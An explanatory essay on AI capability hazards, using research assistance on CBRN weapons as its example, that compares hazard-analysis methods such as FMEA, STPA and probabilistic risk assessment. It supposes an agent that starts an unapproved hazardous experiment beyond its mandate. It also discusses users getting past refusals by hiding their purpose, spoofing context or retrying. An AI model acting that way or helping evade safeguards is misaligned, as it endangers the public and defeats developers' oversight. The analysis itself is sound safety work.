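# Hazards from AI capabilities rather than malfunctions, with research assistance on CBRN threats as the example

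## What a capability hazard is

A capability hazard is a danger that comes from what a system can do, so it remains even when every part works as specified. The phrase is a descriptive label rather than a standard term. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made such hazards a practical concern for developers and governments. A language model that gives sound scientific help also gives it to people with harmful aims, unless someone adds safeguards that prevent harmful use, such as trained refusals or access checks. Much of the worry concerns research relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, mostly in biology.

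Two hypothetical cases show the difference between a malfunction and a capability hazard. In the first, a chemist asks a research assistant built on a language model how to clean up after an experiment, and it confidently gives her a wrong instruction that will injure her if she follows it. In the second, someone who wants to make a weapon asks the same assistant a question without mentioning his purpose. The assistant has no safeguards against such questions, and it gives him a correct, well-organised answer suited to his level of skill.

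An engineer investigating the chemist's case can look for a fault, perhaps an error in the training data or a gap in the testing. In the case of the man who wanted a weapon, the same engineer could find that every part of the system worked correctly. The accuracy that would have protected the chemist is also what helped this man, so a developer who improves the model's chemistry reduces the first danger and, if nothing else changes, increases the second.

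The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that AI systems had generally become more reliable since the previous report. It also found that in 2025 several major developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. These findings are what one would expect if the same skill lay behind both the better reliability and the developers' concern, but they don't prove that one caused the other.

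### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is the damage itself. The 2013 entry on *harm* in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, limits the word to physical injury, damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident more broadly, including violations of human rights and disruption of critical infrastructure. The harms in the narrower definition are enough to make CBRN weapons a serious concern.

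A hazard is a condition or property that can lead to harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, as in Electropedia's entry on *risk* (2013). A bottle of solvent is the same hazard in a locked cupboard as it is beside a lit stove, but the risk is much greater beside the stove. Likewise, a model that could help someone make a weapon is a hazard even if nobody who wants to make one has ever used it. The risk depends on how many such people there are, what other obstacles they face, and how much damage they could do if they succeeded.

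Not everyone defines a hazard as a property. Bengio and colleagues define it as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. According to the British trade association techUK, the OECD defines an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The occupational safety standard in the *Hazard* entry from ERA, the European Union's railway agency, uses the word "source". The difference matters because an analyst who counts only events has nothing to record until someone types a question, whereas one who counts standing properties of the model can list them before release, when there is still time to address them.

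### Fault, failure and capability

A fault is a defect, such as a bug in the code, a wrong value in a table, or an error in the data from which a model learned. A failure, or malfunction, is a system's inability to perform a required function within its specified limits. Faults cause failures, though a fault can sit in a system for years without causing one. With language models, the link is often hard to trace. Bengio and colleagues note that even developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour or anticipate how it will fail, so the engineer in the chemist's case may never find the defect, even though the system clearly failed.

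Their own definition of a malfunction is a failure to operate as intended by the "developer or user", and the "or" causes trouble. The man who wanted a weapon got exactly what he intended. The developer presumably intended no such thing. Read with the user in mind, the assistant worked; read with the developer in mind, it malfunctioned. Tying the word to a specification avoids this, because the test becomes whether the system did what its specification required, which someone can check, and not whether the people around it are happy with the result. (It does make a good deal depend on what the specification requires, and a model that ought to have refused is a harder case than this one.)

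A capability is a task that a system can perform, together with how well and under what conditions it can do so. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to cause harm. A capability exists before anyone misuses it, though people confuse the two. Someone who questions a model in order to cause harm is misusing it, or trying to, but won't succeed if the model can't provide useful information about biology. A very capable model used only by conscientious people in a laboratory is still a hazard, even though no one is misusing it.

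Knowledge and tools that serve both beneficial and harmful ends are dual use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a tool designed to make molecules less toxic, which needed only trivial changes to make them more toxic. Both uses depend on the same information about which molecules are more toxic, so removing it to stop the harmful use would also have removed the beneficial one.

The last term is uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. In a made-up example, if 30 of 100 novices finished a practice task with the internet alone, and 45 of 100 finished it with a model as well, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. The comparison matters because a correct answer isn't necessarily dangerous. A model adds little by giving an answer that is on the first page of any search, but it adds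 a lot by giving one that a novice would have needed months to find and understand, even if none of the facts in it were secret.

### What a language model does when it helps with research

A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text. The model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Further training then shapes how it behaves, including what it refuses. When a scientist asks a question, the model generates an answer piece by piece from the patterns in its weights, sometimes after working through intermediate steps or with the help of a search engine or specialised software. It can summarise literature, draft a plan for an experiment, suggest why an experiment went wrong, or propose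 a design for a protein. It can also combine scattered information and fit the explanation to the person asking, which a search engine mostly leaves to the reader. Two features of this process matter for the two cases. The same process produces true and false answers, and a false one can sound just as confident, which is how the chemist came to trust hers. The model also has no information about why a person is asking beyond what the text and its context reveal.

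### Where taxonomies put it

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Misuse risks arise when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example through biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or fraud. Malfunction risks arise when systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, such as inventing legal citations or giving bad medical advice. Systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The chemist's wrong instruction is a malfunction, and the correct answer to the would-be weapon maker falls under misuse.

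Bengio and colleagues add that the three categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. If the man who had a weapon in mind had received a wrong answer, the case would be both misuse and malfunction, and the malfunction might have protected other people. Bengio and colleagues also mention, under malfunctions, that malicious actors can induce failures by crafting inputs that evade safeguards.

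The scheme has no heading for the capability itself. It sorts hazards by how the harm comes about, so a capability hazard in biology is classified by the malicious person who exploits it. This is reasonable for a policymaker surveying the field, but a little awkward for someone analysing a particular model, because they can examine the model while the malicious person is, so far, hypothetical.

A larger catalogue does have a separate category for the capability. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, partly because people in the field use one word for different problems and different words for one problem. They sorted the risks in two ways, one of which groups them by type of hazard and harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Three of the subdomains relate to the two cases, and Slattery and colleagues counted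 how many of the documents mentioned each subdomain.

| Subdomain | What it covers | Share of documents | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | People using AI to attack computer systems, to develop or improve weapons (CBRN among them), or to cause mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Systems with abilities that raise their potential to cause mass harm | 26% | 5% |
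| Lack of capability or robustness | Systems that do not perform reliably or effectively | 56% | 8% |

Dangerous capabilities and lack of capability are separate risks in the same domain, so an AI system can be hazardous because it is too good at something or because it is not good enough. The definition of dangerous capabilities allows for harm through malicious people, through AI systems pursuing goals at odds with human ones, or through a failure in the system. All three routes require the capability, and blocking one leaves the other two open. However, Slattery and colleagues also count a shortage of safeguards against unintended uses as a design oversight, under lack of capability or robustness, which would put part of the weapon case in the same category as the chemist's.

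More than twice as many documents mention lack of capability as mention dangerous capabilities, yet 60% mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. This may be because authors often name the misuse without naming the capability that makes it possible. The percentages measure what authors wrote about, and Slattery and colleagues did not try to record how likely or severe any risk is. They also have not tested whether people outside the team would sort the same risks the same way.

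Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The wrong instruction would be coded as AI, unintentional, and after deployment. The obvious coding for the weapon answer is human, intentional, and after deployment. That coding reflects the man's guilt but omits the model's contribution, without which he might have made no progress. Slattery and colleagues coded 21% of risks as "other" because the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI, and they concede that choosing between human and machine simplifies the way many risks arise.

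### Causes further back

Some years earlier, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) raised a more basic objection in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected to dividing AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where systems behave in unintended ways. They argued that people who think in these terms tend to look only at the last step in the chain of causes, which is the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then concentrates on that step too, by trying to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, or to make engineers more careful or competent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a structural view of how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation in turn shapes the technology.

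Their main illustration is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and to widen it. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. But if the account is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe while working as intended and without anyone misusing them, so neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes the harm.

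In a second example, incentives caused what looked like a malfunction. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A better vision system would not have removed these incentives.

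Some of this carries over to research assistance on CBRN threats. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have analysts ask, among other things, whether a technology produces dual-use capabilities that could easily spread, and a language model that many people can use fits that description well. They also point out that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same even if one party changed its behaviour. A developer that holds back a biological capability while its competitors release theirs may lose customers and achieve little else. The railway case differs from the weapon case in that the latter involves a person who means harm, and stopping him or denying him the answer would prevent it. Neglecting that last step because the chain is long would be a mistake, as would looking only at it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered the structural view as a complement to the other two, not as a replacement.

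The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes all of this, since it covers harm to which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly. The weapon case therefore belongs in the analysis even though nothing malfunctioned, but the definition gives no guidance on what to do about it. The usual routine is to find the part that failed, repair it and test again. That makes sense for the chemist's wrong instruction, but no part failed when the model gave the correct answer in the weapon case, and making the model worse at chemistry would take the help away from everyone who uses it well.

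## Choosing a hazard analysis method that can find it

Hazard analysis identifies in advance how a system could cause harm. Engineers developed many of the established methods for machines whose parts wear out or break. An analyst who picks one of these out of habit may produce a long and careful list that omits the possibility of a working AI model helping someone build a CBRN weapon. A method's definition of a hazard is the best clue to whether it can find this one.

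### What different traditions count

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, uses a narrow definition that ties a hazard to malfunctioning behaviour. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) explains that this suits cars because the danger usually comes from a subsystem that isn't working properly. The definition would cover the wrong instruction given to the chemist but not the correct answer given to the man who wanted a weapon.

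Machine learning exposed a gap in this approach, since a car's vision system can miss a pedestrian even when nothing is broken. The industry therefore introduced ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. Engineers describe the behaviour they want, then try to reduce the number of situations in which the car might not deliver it. They now consider inadequate components as well as broken ones, but they are still looking for ways the system could do less than it should.

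An analyst who borrows ISO 21448 for a research assistant needs to check whether its provisions on misuse cover people who intend harm as well as those who don't. A driver who falls asleep because the car seems to steer itself is misusing it, and so is a driver who aims it at a crowd. A louder warning might wake the first driver, but the second would ignore it. A rule written for the sleeping driver therefore offers little protection against someone who means harm.

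MIL-STD-882E, the United States military's standard for system safety, needs a similar check. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, recommends it as a basis for assessing AI, and OpenAI's hazard table for its code-writing model Codex had already drawn on it. She prefers it to methods from hardware engineering because it covers the whole system, including behaviour that emerges only when the parts work together. But the standard aims to prevent mishaps, and in ordinary English a mishap is an accident. An analyst who reads the word that way will exclude deliberate attacks before the analysis starts, however broad the rest of the method is.

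Process safety, the discipline covering chemical plants and refineries, commonly treats a hazard as an inherent property of a substance. Chlorine is poisonous even in a sound tank, so the hazard exists when everything is working. Engineers can reduce it by keeping less chlorine on site or using a less toxic substance. Of all these definitions, this one comes closest to describing a capability hazard. The comparison is limited because a research assistant is meant to provide its knowledge, whereas a plant has to contain its chlorine.

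### Looking for broken parts with FMEA

Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how each component of a system can fail and what would follow. The analyst divides the system into components and lists the ways each could fail, called its failure modes. For each failure mode, the analyst traces the effect on neighbouring parts and then on the whole system, and estimates how likely and how serious it is. Engineers deal with the worst failure modes first, perhaps by adding a backup or choosing a stronger part.

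Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain the reasoning behind this in their handbook on a rival method. The analyst assumes that component failures cause accidents, estimates the probability of each failure separately, and combines the estimates into a reliability figure, which is used as a proxy for safety. They argue that this works only if components behave the same way alone as they do together, and if the analyst can understand their interactions two at a time. These assumptions held well enough for older electromechanical systems.

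Suppose a company runs a research assistant made up of a language model, a tool for searching the scientific literature, a web page where people type questions, and the servers that run them. The assistant has no safeguards against harmful requests. An FMEA of it might include these entries.

| Component | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives a false answer that sounds confident | A chemist follows it and hurts herself |
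| Literature search | Returns a paper that its journal has withdrawn | A team plans an experiment around bad data |
| Web page | Cuts off the end of a long answer | A user never sees the warning at the bottom |
| Servers | Stop responding | Researchers lose a day's work |

The company should fix all of these. But they don't include the correct answer given to the man who wanted a weapon, and the analyst can't easily add it, because each row needs a failure and nothing failed. In *STPA Introduction*, a set of tutorial slides, Thomas (2024) says more generally that models of accidents as chains of failures exclude intended and specified behaviour.

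A component can only fail at a function that somebody has given it, and nobody gave this language model the job of refusing, so "fails to refuse" doesn't belong in its row. Thomas notes that listing a system's functions and asking how each might fail doesn't help an analyst spot a missing function. If the company later added a filter for dangerous requests, FMEA would be a sensible way to examine how the filter might fail.

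Even the row on false answers is less useful than it looks. Khlaaf points out that FMEA comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and will recur until someone changes the design. Language models are harder still to analyze, because their designers decide how they learn but not what they learn. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) add in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an analyst can split a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but can't do the same with a neural network. So the model, the assistant's most important component, takes up a single row with no reliable failure rate. Khlaaf would keep FMEA for defects in components, as one part of a wider assessment.

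### A loss in which every part worked

Critics of failure-based methods often cite the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. It was designed to slow down using the Martian atmosphere, a parachute and finally its descent engines, which the software had to switch off as soon as sensitive sensors on the legs detected touchdown. But the legs vibrated when they unfolded during the descent, and the sensors sent a brief signal. The software registered this as a touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. According to Thomas, the spacecraft hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

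Each component did what its designers had specified. The vibration was within the design limits, the sensors were supposed to send the signal, and the software was supposed to cut the engines when it arrived. Nobody had written a requirement to ignore false signals from the unfolding legs, perhaps because, as Leveson and Thomas suggest, the original plan did not have the software running at that point. The engineers started it early to spread the load on the processor.

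Both accounts come from people who developed the rival method, and the case suits them very well. A sceptic could fairly reply that there was a defect after all, in the requirements, but an analyst who checks each component against its requirements won't find that defect.

The lander shows that a system can cause a loss while every component works. The same is true in the weapon case, but nobody wanted the spacecraft to crash. If an engineer had noticed the problem, the whole team would have welcomed a fix, which would probably have done little harm to the mission, since a landing doesn't depend on false signals from the legs. The man who wants a weapon is pleased with his answer and will resist attempts to withhold it, including by looking for another way to get it when one is blocked. Withholding it also affects other people, who need much of the same information for good reasons.

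### Looking for unsafe control with STPA

The alternative method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst asks which decisions or commands could lead to harm, and why a person or system would issue them, rather than asking what could break. The four steps are to define the purpose of the analysis, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and explain how they could come about.

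An analyst using STPA begins by listing losses. A loss involves anything of value that stakeholders find unacceptable to lose, such as a life, a spacecraft, a reputation or a secret. For the research assistant, the list might start with injuries to users, wasted research and leaks of unpublished data. If it stops there, the analysis may never cover the weapon case. The analyst also has to include the death or injury of other people in a deliberate attack.

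The next step is to identify the hazards that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. They draw the boundary of the system around what its designers can control. The designers of a nuclear power plant can't control the wind or move the nearby city, but they can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The designers of the research assistant can't control its users' intentions, so those intentions are part of the system's surroundings.

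A hazard in STPA has to be a state that the designers want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" doesn't qualify, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. "Assistant gives correct help with biology" doesn't qualify either, since that is the assistant's normal work. A process safety engineer would list the capability itself as a hazard, but an analyst using STPA has to describe a situation in which it becomes dangerous, such as "assistant gives substantial help with a weapon to someone who could use it to cause harm".

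The control structure is a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The company controls the model by training and configuring it, and gets feedback from tests and records of use. The model controls what help it gives, and its feedback is whatever the user types. It doesn't control the user, who is free to ignore its help. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) considered whether a system controls its user when they applied STPA to one that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. They concluded that the system would constrain the doctors' decisions if the hospital made its use compulsory.

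An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an automatic brake that comes on during a normal take-off. The same command is necessary on landing, and engineers would never have included it if it were unsafe in every context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a control action can be unsafe, and all four apply to the research assistant.

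| How the action is unsafe | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't provide it | The assistant leaves out a warning when a chemist asks how to clean up | Injury to a user |
| The controller provides it | The assistant gives correct help when the person asking means to build a weapon | Death or injury in an attack |
| The timing or order is wrong | The assistant gives a warning after the step to which it applies | Injury to a user |
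| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant keeps helping after earlier questions have revealed a harmful purpose | Death or injury in an attack |

Correct help in a harmful context, which the FMEA had no place for, now has its own row. The row for actions that the controller doesn't provide also matters, because a company that reacts by withholding too much help will cause a different kind of loss. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device worked, but it also disabled all the cars when they travelled by ferry, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

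In the last step, the analyst writes scenarios that explain why the unsafe action would happen. Controllers act on a picture of the situation, which engineers call a process model, and the picture can be wrong. The lander's software received a misleading signal, while the research assistant may receive none, since the man didn't mention his purpose. Thomas borrows four conditions from control theory: a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of how the system works. A developer can give an assistant the goal of not helping with weapons, and the assistant can act on it by refusing, but it often has no way to find out who is asking or why. The analyst can turn the unsafe action into a clear requirement never to give such help in that context, but the company can't fully meet that requirement by changing the model alone.

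### The loss that nobody listed

STPA depends on the list of losses, because every unsafe action must trace back to a hazard and every hazard to a loss. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts who find an important unsafe action with no matching hazard to revise the list, so an early omission can be corrected if somebody notices it.

Rismani and colleagues give an example of how it can persist. They tried STPA on three AI systems and turned the experience into a guideline called PHASE, in which one type of unsafe control action covers both misuse and poor design decisions. One of their cases was image generators that artists use to plan videos, for which they listed six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They also identified the hazard that a video spreads false and harmful information, and linked it to the losses of quality and reputation. None of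 the six losses covered the people this information would harm, even though the analysts had a category for misuse and had recognised the information as harmful.

They advise drawing losses from existing taxonomies, regulations and the people the system affects. This would help with weapons, because the catalogue by Slattery and colleagues includes them.

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has been compared with older methods many times, and that in every comparison it found all the scenarios the others found and many more, in less time and at lower cost. They have developed or taught the method, so their claim carries less weight than an independent one would. Finding more ways to reach a loss already on the list is also a different task from identifying the loss. STPA is designed for worst-case analysis, so an analyst can use it to establish that correct help could reach a weapon maker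 without learning how likely this is or whether the help would make much difference.

### Harm from a system that meets its intent

Khlaaf gives a more general reason to start from losses. She objects that AI developers often treat a system as safe if it does what people intend, a goal often called value alignment. In engineering, she argues, a statement of what people want from a system is a requirement, while safety means preventing the system from harming people, property or the environment. That harm can come from the intent itself as well as from a failure to achieve it. A system that meets a well-meant specification can still do harm that nobody has explored, so it still needs a separate risk assessment.

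The research assistant fits this description closely. It met a well-meant specification, "Answer scientific questions correctly and clearly." That specification was incomplete, as an alignment researcher might point out, because an assistant with good values would never help make a weapon. But the developer would need some kind of hazard analysis to find out what was missing.

Khlaaf also claims that safety methods suit such harms better than threat modelling, in which security specialists work out who might attack a system and how. She defines safety as concerning harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security as concerning harm done to the system by its surroundings. Security specialists usually protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and all three were intact in the weapon case. The man asked a question and read the answer, without stealing the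 model, altering it or taking it offline, so someone looking only for attacks on the system would have found nothing wrong. Khlaaf adds that security scoring schemes rate individual vulnerabilities, often subjectively, and don't model threats at the level of the design.

Her claim is harder to defend once the company responds. The wind doesn't change direction because a power plant has built a wall, but a person who is refused can try again. Suppose the company adds a filter that misses one dangerous request in a hundred during tests. An engineer might treat 1% as the chance of failure for a valve, but here it would understate the risk from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Someone who learned from each refusal would presumably do better.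 Leveson and Thomas make a related point about older safety methods, which can only assign probabilities to failures that are random. People don't behave randomly in the way that this requires.

STPA can handle part of this problem because it doesn't rely on failure rates. To include an adversary, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst also ask, when writing scenarios, how someone could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or disclose the commands and feedback. This covers a user who lies about his job, because he has spoofed the feedback. It doesn't cover a user who leaves out his purpose, although the analyst could still catch that case as one of missing information. The added question also reveals little about what the adversary already knows or would try next, which a threat model describes.

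Khlaaf concedes that threat modelling can help to stop attackers from manipulating a model into causing harm, but she would use it within a larger safety assessment, with threats as one type of hazard. This order seems right for the research assistant, because an analyst who began with threats to the system might protect the servers and overlook the danger in the assistant's answers. Once the assistant has safeguards, though, people will attack them, so the analyst also needs security methods and has to repeat the work as the attackers change.

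Her own proposal is to use an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as a motorway in clear weather. She argues that a general-purpose model has so many applications that its risks are intractable without one, and that analysts should assess each intended use separately. A research assistant for the vetted staff of one laboratory could have such a domain. Writing one for an assistant that anyone can use for anything is much harder, and a person who wants a weapon has no reason to stay within it.

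### Lost function or dangerous capability

Frameworks designed for AI also differ over where to start. Schnitzer and colleagues define AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's inability to work as intended. They list 24, among them incorrect data labels, poor documentation, and data drift, in which inputs gradually diverge from the training data. They define only one, data poisoning, as an attack. The attacker targets the system itself by slipping malicious data into its training set.

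Schnitzer and colleagues tested the framework on a neural network that detects a type of power grid fault that can start wildfires and is difficult even for specialists to identify. Loss of function was the right concern there, because the network does harm by missing a fault. They also considered attacks with manipulated data, but judged them extremely unlikely given the effort involved. For a research assistant, the same list could make matters worse, because a developer who dealt with all 24 hazards would have a more accurate assistant, which would also be more useful to the man who wanted a weapon.

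Schnitzer and colleagues call their list preliminary, and they allow the intended functionality to include more than accuracy. In their example, a program that screens job applications should also treat men and women equally. A developer could likewise include "gives no help with weapons" in the intended functionality of a research assistant. But someone would have to think of weapons first, just as someone using STPA has to think of the losses first.

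Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment to start from what an AI system can do. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use the original method to estimate the likelihood and severity of harmful sequences of events, such as those that could damage a reactor core. AI systems have no comparable history of failures and don't divide neatly into components, so the adapted method works from features of the system and uses broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

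The project's hazard taxonomy, PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, has four main categories. Capabilities are general abilities such as reasoning, and domain knowledge is specific expertise that could enable harm. Affordances are the ways the system interacts with its surroundings, including the tools it can use and who has access to it. Impact domains are the places where harm occurs, from a person's body to the biosphere. The taxonomy lists life and environmental sciences as a high-risk area of knowledge, along with the physical sciences and engineering. An analyst can therefore flag the assistant's knowledge of biology as a possible source of harm without first imagining a malfunction or a malicious user. The analyst then works forward from the knowledge to possible harms and backward from the harms to whatever made them possible.

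The weakness of this approach is its breadth. "Life and environmental sciences" covers advice on greenfly as well as advice on dangerous pathogens, so an analyst can use the category to decide where to look, but not to identify a particular hazard. The published taxonomy doesn't list individual hazards either, though examples are to follow. STPA can add some of this detail because the analyst must state who receives the help, in what context, and what loss could result. For research assistance, it makes sense to use the taxonomy to list the capability, then STPA to work out how it could lead to a loss, and to use FMEA only for the parts that can fail.

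### Hazards in frontier safety cases

Developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the AI versions leave out much of the original method. They complain, for example, that people who write these cases identify hazards inconsistently.

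Feakins and colleagues refer cautiously to "potentially some inconsistencies", and their example is goal misspecification, in which developers give a system a goal that differs from what they want. Engineers already recognise this as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage or a certain number of deaths, or only when a superintelligent system is scheming against its developers. They attribute part of the difficulty to different starting points. Clymer and colleagues, in an influential account of safety cases, considered only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues considered a broader range of hazards, including help with making weapons.

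The criticism also applies to CBRN threats. A definition that starts at thousands of deaths would exclude a model that could help someone poison 20 people, even if the same knowledge could kill thousands in other circumstances. Severity is part of risk, and an analyst who uses it to decide what counts as a hazard may discard a case before anyone has estimated how bad it could become. A developer with limited time has good reason to concentrate on the worst outcomes, but can do so after listing the hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to record any losses they deliberately exclude, which at least lets a reviewer challenge those decisions.

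Feakins and colleagues don't entirely avoid the problem themselves. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, but their worked example treats "CBRN capabilities" as a hazardous event. By their own definitions, a capability is a hazard, and the hazardous event would be someone's use of it.

They also complain that frontier safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. Aircraft engines are safe, they argue, because of engineering decisions throughout development, not simply because the engines pass their tests. They attribute a model's CBRN capability partly to its training data, so the time to raise the hazard is while the developer is still choosing that data.

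## Telling a capability hazard from a failed safeguard or a malfunction

An analyst who finds a hazard must also decide what kind it is, because that affects who should work on it and what they should do. Suppose the company behind the research assistant has now trained it to refuse requests for help with weapons, but later learns that someone got such help anyway. The engineers could treat this as a bug, a gap in the safeguards, or a consequence of the model's capability in biology.

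### The specification test

An analyst can distinguish these cases fairly well by asking whether the hazard would remain if every component had met its specification. If it would, it is a capability hazard. If it wouldn't, some component fell short, and the classification depends on that component's purpose. The case is an ordinary malfunction if the component was meant to do the system's ordinary work, such as answering questions, and a failed safeguard if it was meant to restrict what the system does, as a trained refusal is.

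Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly distinguishes cases where a model succeeds at something people don't want from cases where it fails at something they do want, and places CBRN threats in the first group. Wisakanto and colleagues have analysts look for both kinds of case, and for combinations in which a capability makes a failing worse.

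The test needs a specification. Suppose the company's specification has two requirements: the assistant must answer scientific questions correctly, and it must refuse when a conversation reveals a harmful purpose. The table applies the test to five cases.

| Case | Would the hazard remain if every component met its specification? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives correct help to a malicious user who hides his purpose | Yes | Capability hazard |
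| The assistant helps a user whose purpose is plain, because its refusal failed | Not by this route, but the capability would remain | Failed safeguard, with a capability hazard behind it |
| A wrong answer injures an honest user | No | Malfunction |
| A wrong answer defeats a malicious user | Yes, and it would be greater | Malfunction that masks a capability hazard |
| An agent takes a dangerous step that nobody asked for | It depends on what the specification permits | Malfunction or capability hazard |

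The man who wanted a weapon is the clearest case. He said nothing about his purpose, so the assistant met both requirements by helping him. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly describes misuse as a case where the system may work exactly as designed and human intent creates the risk.

A failed refusal needs two entries in the analyst's records, one for the refusal and one for the capability. Failed refusals also seem to be common. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of beginners working on computer-based biology problems, the vast majority of those given language models did not mention any difficulty getting past the safeguards. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, but a safeguard that worked well would probably have drawn more complaints.

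The wrong answer that injures the chemist is an ordinary malfunction, and a correct answer would have prevented the injury. The company's records also show the wrong answer that defeats a malicious user as an error, but one that did no harm. If an analyst files it with the other errors, engineers working on accuracy will correct it, and the next person with the same purpose will get an answer that works. Such cases are also hard to find. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, listed as an open problem for laboratory trials how to search hundreds of pages for places where the models gave wrong advice.

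An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, often using other software. Suppose a laboratory tells an agent to finish a study on schedule, and the agent starts an unapproved experiment with a hazardous material. The agent malfunctioned if its specification allowed only approved experiments. If the specification was only to finish the study, the agent met it, and the hazard would remain however well the components worked. Either way, the agent had to be capable of arranging the experiment.

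This last case is still hypothetical for weapons. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained biological materials for one, or released a pathogen. The article warns that agents with broad research goals, access to outside tools and weak oversight could take dangerous steps that their supervisors neither requested nor expected. An analyst who considers only what users might request would miss these steps.

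### The refusal objection

A critic can say that the test works only because the company wrote a modest specification. Once a developer trains a model to refuse to help with weapons, refusing is part of what the model is supposed to do, so a model that helps anyway is malfunctioning, like a lock that opens for the wrong key. The developer could also specify that the assistant must never help anyone make a weapon. Every harmful answer would then breach the specification, including the one given to the man who hid his purpose, and nothing would count as a capability hazard.

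The critic can also cite *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012), which distinguishes a fault in a program from a fault in the software as a whole. A program fault can't exist without a specification, but the software as a whole may include the requirements document. On the broader view, leaving refusal out of the requirements was itself a fault, like the missing requirement in the Mars Polar Lander's software.

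The critic can also argue that the valve on a chlorine tank is a separate object from the chlorine, while the same weights in a language model produce both its refusals and its answers about chemistry. It may therefore seem artificial to treat the refusals as a barrier and the knowledge of chemistry as the hazard behind it.

A refusal is a safeguard that keeps users from drawing on a model's dangerous capabilities. When it fails, a user may get a great deal of help from a model with extensive knowledge of weapons, but gets nothing useful from a model without such knowledge. The failed safeguard therefore can't be the whole hazard. This holds even though refusal behavior and knowledge are stored in the same weights, because developers can train a model to refuse more often without removing its knowledge.

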